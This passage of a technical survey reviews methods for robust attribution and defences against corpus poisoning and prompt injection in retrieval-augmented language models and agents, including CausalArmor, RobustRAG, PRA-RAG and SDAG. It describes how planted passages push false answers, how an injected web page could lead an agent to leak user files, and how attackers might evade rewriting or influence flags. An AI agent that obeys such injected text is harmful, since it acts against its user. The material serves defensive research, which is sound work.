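A guarantee of stable scores, accurate scores or safe answers does not imply either of the other two. A tool that gave each of the ten bridge passages a score of 0.1, regardless of the passage's content, would be perfectly stable but useless. A leave-one-out score can accurately measure how much the answer "1961" depends on the planted passage while the user still reads "1961". A system can also keep its answers safe without computing any score.

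### Keeping the top of the ranking in place

Smoothing a network limits how far its explanations can move overall. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong thing to control, because people only look at the top few features. When they altered an image in two ways, the saliency map that stayed closer to the original kept 36% of the original's 50 most important features, while the more distant map kept 92%. The top of the ranking also matters for a tracer that returns five suspect passages.

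For two features $i$ and $j$, let $h$ be the gap between their gradient scores. Chen and colleagues define the "thickness" $\Theta$ of the ranking as the average gap along the straight line from the original input $x$ to an altered one, averaged over altered inputs within a distance $\epsilon$. They derive the bound

$$\Theta \;\ge\; h(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\lVert H_i - H_j\rVert,$$

where $H_i$ describes how fast the score of feature $i$ changes with the input. A defender can therefore lower the curvature, as smoothing does, or widen the gap. Their training method, R2ET, does both. It rewards wide gaps between the top features and the rest, which has the same effect as training against an attacker but takes much less computation.

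The guarantee covers only the average gap along the line, so two features can still swap places at the far end. With a gap of 0.20, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a norm of 3, the bound is 0.05, so the average gap stays positive. But the gap at the far end could be $0.20 - 0.30 = -0.10$, and a negative gap means that the features have swapped. The bound also uses only the curvature at the original input, so it is accurate only if the curvature changes little nearby. A further theorem limits the number of steps that one particular attack needs before it swaps a pair or stops without success, but a defender would want to know the minimum work an attacker must do, and the theorem gives only a maximum.

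*Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on three tables of records, small images and graphs of brain networks, but none on text. Its proofs cover tiny shifts in the input values, not changes of wording.

### Training for stability, and why attention resists it

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) reports that training with a high learning rate can stabilise gradient scores with less computation. Training adjusts a network's weights in steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Large steps tend to overshoot narrow valleys in the network's error, so training ends up in flat regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. The paper proves, under idealised assumptions about training, that this flatness carries over to the input and so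 lowers the curvature that makes gradients easy to manipulate.

They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the gradient's direction that a small alteration could cause, with a penalty for changing the output. This measure ranges from 0 to about 2. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50, a conventional image network, and ViT-B/16, an image model built on attention.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
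|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Smoother units added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The large learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty, and the penalty made training roughly four times slower. In the last row, ResNet-50 became perfectly stable once its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing, which is a practical example of the useless constant score.

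Those figures are for gradients. Attention behaves differently because the weights in a head must add up to one. If a head can put 0.8 on one of three tokens and 0.1 on each of the others, an attacker who swaps the 0.8 with another token's 0.1 changes the weights by a distance of 0.99. If the head's most uneven possible split is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a similar swap changes them by only 0.14. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this evenness by entropy, which is higher when the weights are more even. They prove that the worst possible change shrinks as a layer's minimum possible entropy rises. Large learning rates lower that minimum, so training that stabilises gradients can make attention less stable.

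This is awkward for tracing, which relies on uneven attention. If a model always spread its attention evenly, its scores would be stable but wouldn't identify any passage. But the proof covers all patterns of weights that the entropy allows, whether or not any actual input produces them, so it doesn't show that attention scores are easy to manipulate with words.

Replacing softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one restored the gains, but this worked well only with certain functions and rules out reusing existing trained models. All the networks were image classifiers trained from scratch. The proof for attention assumes a fixed input length, and Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that extending it to varying lengths is difficult. So neither line of work offers a guarantee for a language model that reads ten passages of text.

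### All leave-one-out scores from fewer runs

Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing each part, but they require one run per part, which takes a lot of compute when the parts are the tokens of a long document. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) that under a certain condition the number of runs need not grow with the number of parts.

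They give each part $i$ a dial $w_i$ that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted) and works by gradually masking attention to that part. Let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the answer at a given setting of the dials. The aim is to estimate $\phi$ with one dial at 1 and the rest at 0, for every part. A single backward pass gives the slope for all the dials, and a plain gradient score stops there. The method adds the higher-order terms. If there were only second-order ones, the function would be

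$$\phi(w) = c + b^\top w + w^\top A w,$$

and deleting part $i$ would give $c + b_i + A_{ii}$. The slopes supply $b_i$, so only the diagonal of $A$ is missing. To estimate it, draw a random vector $g$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$. One call to the model is enough to compute $Ag$, and then

$$g_i\,(Ag)_i = A_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\, g_i g_j.$$

The sum averages to zero over many draws, so each call improves the estimates for all parts at once. The actual method uses complex random numbers, which make this work at higher orders too. It also deletes the parts whose estimates look noisiest.

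Achieving an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls, and never more than the number of parts. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to this type of call can do substantially better.

The condition is called stability, although here it applies to the model's response to the dials and not to the scores. If $T^{(r)}$ collects all effects of order $r$, including interactions among $r$ parts, then for every $B > 0$

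$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}.$$

With $B = 4$, second-order effects can be at most $\alpha(4)/16$ and third-order effects at most $\alpha(4)/64$. The guaranteed error bound is $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$, so the guarantee weakens as $\alpha(4)$ grows. If a dial affected the output like the sine function used earlier to show how gradients mislead, $\alpha(4)$ would have more than 17,000 digits.

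For $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 90% chance of success, the method takes about 9,000 calls with the settings in the proof, so removing the parts one by one takes fewer calls for any context with fewer parts than that. In practice, fewer calls may be enough. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short texts, one of which contained the answer, using eight random draws per trial. They deleted the text with the answer outright and estimated the effects of the other eleven. The estimated size of the effects fell from the first order to the fourth, as the condition requires, but this doesn't establish that the condition holds for higher orders or other texts. They describe the experiments as "extremely minimal". The other eleven texts were all irrelevant, so nothing competed with the true answer.

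The estimates covered by the theorem also share the main weakness of leave-one-out. In the earlier example with two copies of the false date, each copy had a true score of 0.01, but removing both lowered the log-probability by 2.94. If $\phi$ were quadratic, the interaction between the copies would be about $-1.46$, and a single draw would miss each score by that amount. More draws would reduce the error until the estimate settled at 0.01, so both copies would wrongly appear to have little effect on the answer.

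### Training a model on the removals that explain it

Another objection to removal is that a context with a part missing may be unlike anything the model has seen. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose to address this during training. In August 2026 they presented Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs.

A faithful attribution can be defined by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$, so that $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$, where $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ is the change predicted from the scores. Validity means that training prepared the model for this type of intervention.

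Steerling-8B learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all, has been replaced with a mask token. It therefore learns to treat the mask token as missing information, so an overseer who masks the planted bridge passage gives it a familiar kind of input. A model trained only to predict the next word has no such token. However, training masks tokens independently, so Steerling-8B will rarely have seen a whole passage masked while the surrounding text stayed intact.

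Attribution is exact for part of the model. The model's predictions pass through a layer that includes about 33,000 labelled concepts, and the score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. For the input, however, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, starting the path at the mask token. In the usual form of this method, all tokens move along the path together, so their scores add up to the effect of the whole prompt, but one token's score can differ from the effect of masking that token alone. The path also passes through blends of mask and token that did not occur in training. An overseer could avoid both problems by masking each passage and running the model again.

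The loss in ability seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the method requires a new model, so it can't make existing models easier to explain. The training objectives reward restoring text and recognising concepts, but not keeping scores correct on text written to mislead.

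### CausalArmor's bound on harmful actions

Kim and colleagues offer a promise about safety itself. They bound the probability that an agent takes any harmful action in a task of $T$ steps when CausalArmor has flagged text rewritten:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of harmful actions available. The bound rests on two assumptions:

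1. With the rewritten text removed, the agent prefers the right action to every harmful one. The difference in log-probability is at least $\beta > 0$.
2. The rewritten text supports the right action more than any harmful one, by at least $\gamma > 0$ on the same scale.

The agent's preference in the full context is its preference without the rewritten text plus that text's contribution, so it is at least $\beta + \gamma$. Each harmful action therefore has a probability of at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Summing these probabilities over all harmful actions and all steps proves the bound.

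With 10 steps and 20 harmful actions, the bound is $200 \times e^{-10} \approx 0.009$, or 0.9%, when $\beta + \gamma = 10$. When $\beta + \gamma = 3$, it is about 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only when $\beta + \gamma$ exceeds 5.3. A bound of 1% requires the right action to be 20,000 times as likely as each harmful one at every step.

An attacker would contest the second assumption, because it amounts to assuming that the defence has worked. In the bridge example, the agent reads a web page about the bridge and should email the opening year to a colleague. Suppose that without the page it sends the email with probability 0.60 and leaks the user's files with probability 0.001, so $\beta$ is $\ln(0.60/0.001) \approx 6.4$. If the rewritten page favoured neither action, $\gamma$ would be zero and the bound would be 33%. Now suppose the rewriting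 fails, the injection survives, and the agent leaks the files with probability 0.80, which leaves at most 0.20 for the email. The total preference is then at most $\ln(0.20/0.80) \approx -1.4$, so $\gamma$ is at most $-7.8$ and the formula gives a bound of at least 800.

The attacker can break the assumption by wording the injection so that the rewriting model leaves it intact, or by keeping its influence score low enough that CausalArmor never flags it. Avoiding the flag also puts the first assumption in doubt, because the proof only removes text that CausalArmor has rewritten, so an unflagged injection stays in the context where $\beta$ is measured.

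Kim and colleagues support the second assumption by showing that, on AgentDojo, rewriting sharply reduced the influence of injected text and made the user's request dominant again. They acknowledge that this doesn't estimate $\gamma$ for every harmful action. They support the first assumption by noting that strong agents complete most ordinary tasks, but this falls short of showing a preference of 20,000 to 1. They describe the guarantee as conditional and advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

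The bound also depends on what counts as an action. Kim and colleagues count harmful tools, but a transfer to Alice and a transfer to Mallory use the same tool. If each of 20 tools could be misused in 10,000 ways, by varying the recipient or other details, there would be 200,000 harmful actions, and $\beta + \gamma$ would have to exceed 14.5 before the bound fell below 1.

### Answering from each passage separately

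Some designs limit how much influence a passage can have, so they don't need to measure it. One is RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers, for instance by a vote.

Suppose four of ten genuine passages give 1934 and the other six produce no answer. A planted passage adds one vote for 1961 and may push a genuine passage out of the top ten, so it can cut the lead by at most two. With $p$ planted passages, 1934 wins if $4 - 2p > 0$, which holds for one planted passage but not for two. The argument depends only on how many passages the attacker plants, so it covers adaptive attacks with any wording. It assumes that enough genuine passages answer the question on their own and that the attacker can't plant more passages than this limit.

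Some attacks still succeed when those assumptions may not hold. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which mainly presents an attack, also tests this kind of voting. The attack success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding two defences at the retrieval stage lowered it to 21.3%, but answers took eleven times as long. The remaining attacks may have succeeded because too few genuine passages answered the question, or because the system counted answers as equal if their embeddings were similar enough. Such a rule might count "The bridge opened in 1934" and "The bridge opened in 1961" as the same answer, since they differ by only one number.

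*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines embeddings of several passages at a time and picks the centre of the smallest ball that covers a majority of them. This certifies a limit on how far planted passages can shift the result. With 20% of the retrieved passages planted, it answered 68% of MS-MARCO questions correctly using Vicuna-7B, and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. It did better than RobustRAG in the same comparison. The limit on distance doesn't guarantee that the date is right, since changing 1934 to 1961 may move a sentence's embedding very little.

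The main drawback of isolation is that it handles questions that need several passages poorly. If one passage says that the bridge opened in the same year as the library and another says that the library opened in 1934, neither passage alone shows when the bridge opened, so 1934 gets no votes. For the same reason, isolation defeats an attacker who splits a lie between two passages. Answering from groups of passages helps with such questions, but the larger the groups, the larger the share that contain planted text. With two planted passages among ten, 62% of pairs are free of planted text, compared with 47% of groups of three.

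### Blocking attention between passages

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes SDAG, a milder form of separation that puts all passages in one context but changes the attention mask so that tokens in one passage can't attend to tokens in another. Tokens in the question and the answer can still attend to every passage, so the model can combine facts from two passages in its answer, but it can't use one passage to interpret another. Unlike voting, the mask doesn't limit how much one passage can influence the answer, so the answer can still take most of its information from a planted passage.

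Dekel and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. They report that SDAG substantially lowered the attack success rate compared with ordinary attention. With a single planted passage, it consistently beat two existing defences. For several planted passages, they recommend combining it with another defence. SDAG reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but brief additional training made up for the loss.

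Their explanation is that ordinary attention allows harmful interactions between planted and genuine passages. In the main single-passage tests, though, the planted passage came last, and these models only attend to earlier text, so the genuine passages could not have drawn on it even without SDAG. SDAG must have helped there for another reason, perhaps because it stopped the planted passage from drawing on the genuine ones. Results were similar when the planted passage came first or at a random position.

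The attackers in these tests chose from a pool of five ready-made false passages, either at random or by similarity to the genuine passages. Attacks worked better when the planted passage was more similar to the genuine ones. Choosing by similarity requires some knowledge of what the system retrieves, but none of the strategies was designed to get around the mask. An attacker who knew about the mask would concentrate on the planted passage's direct influence on the answer, which the mask does not block.
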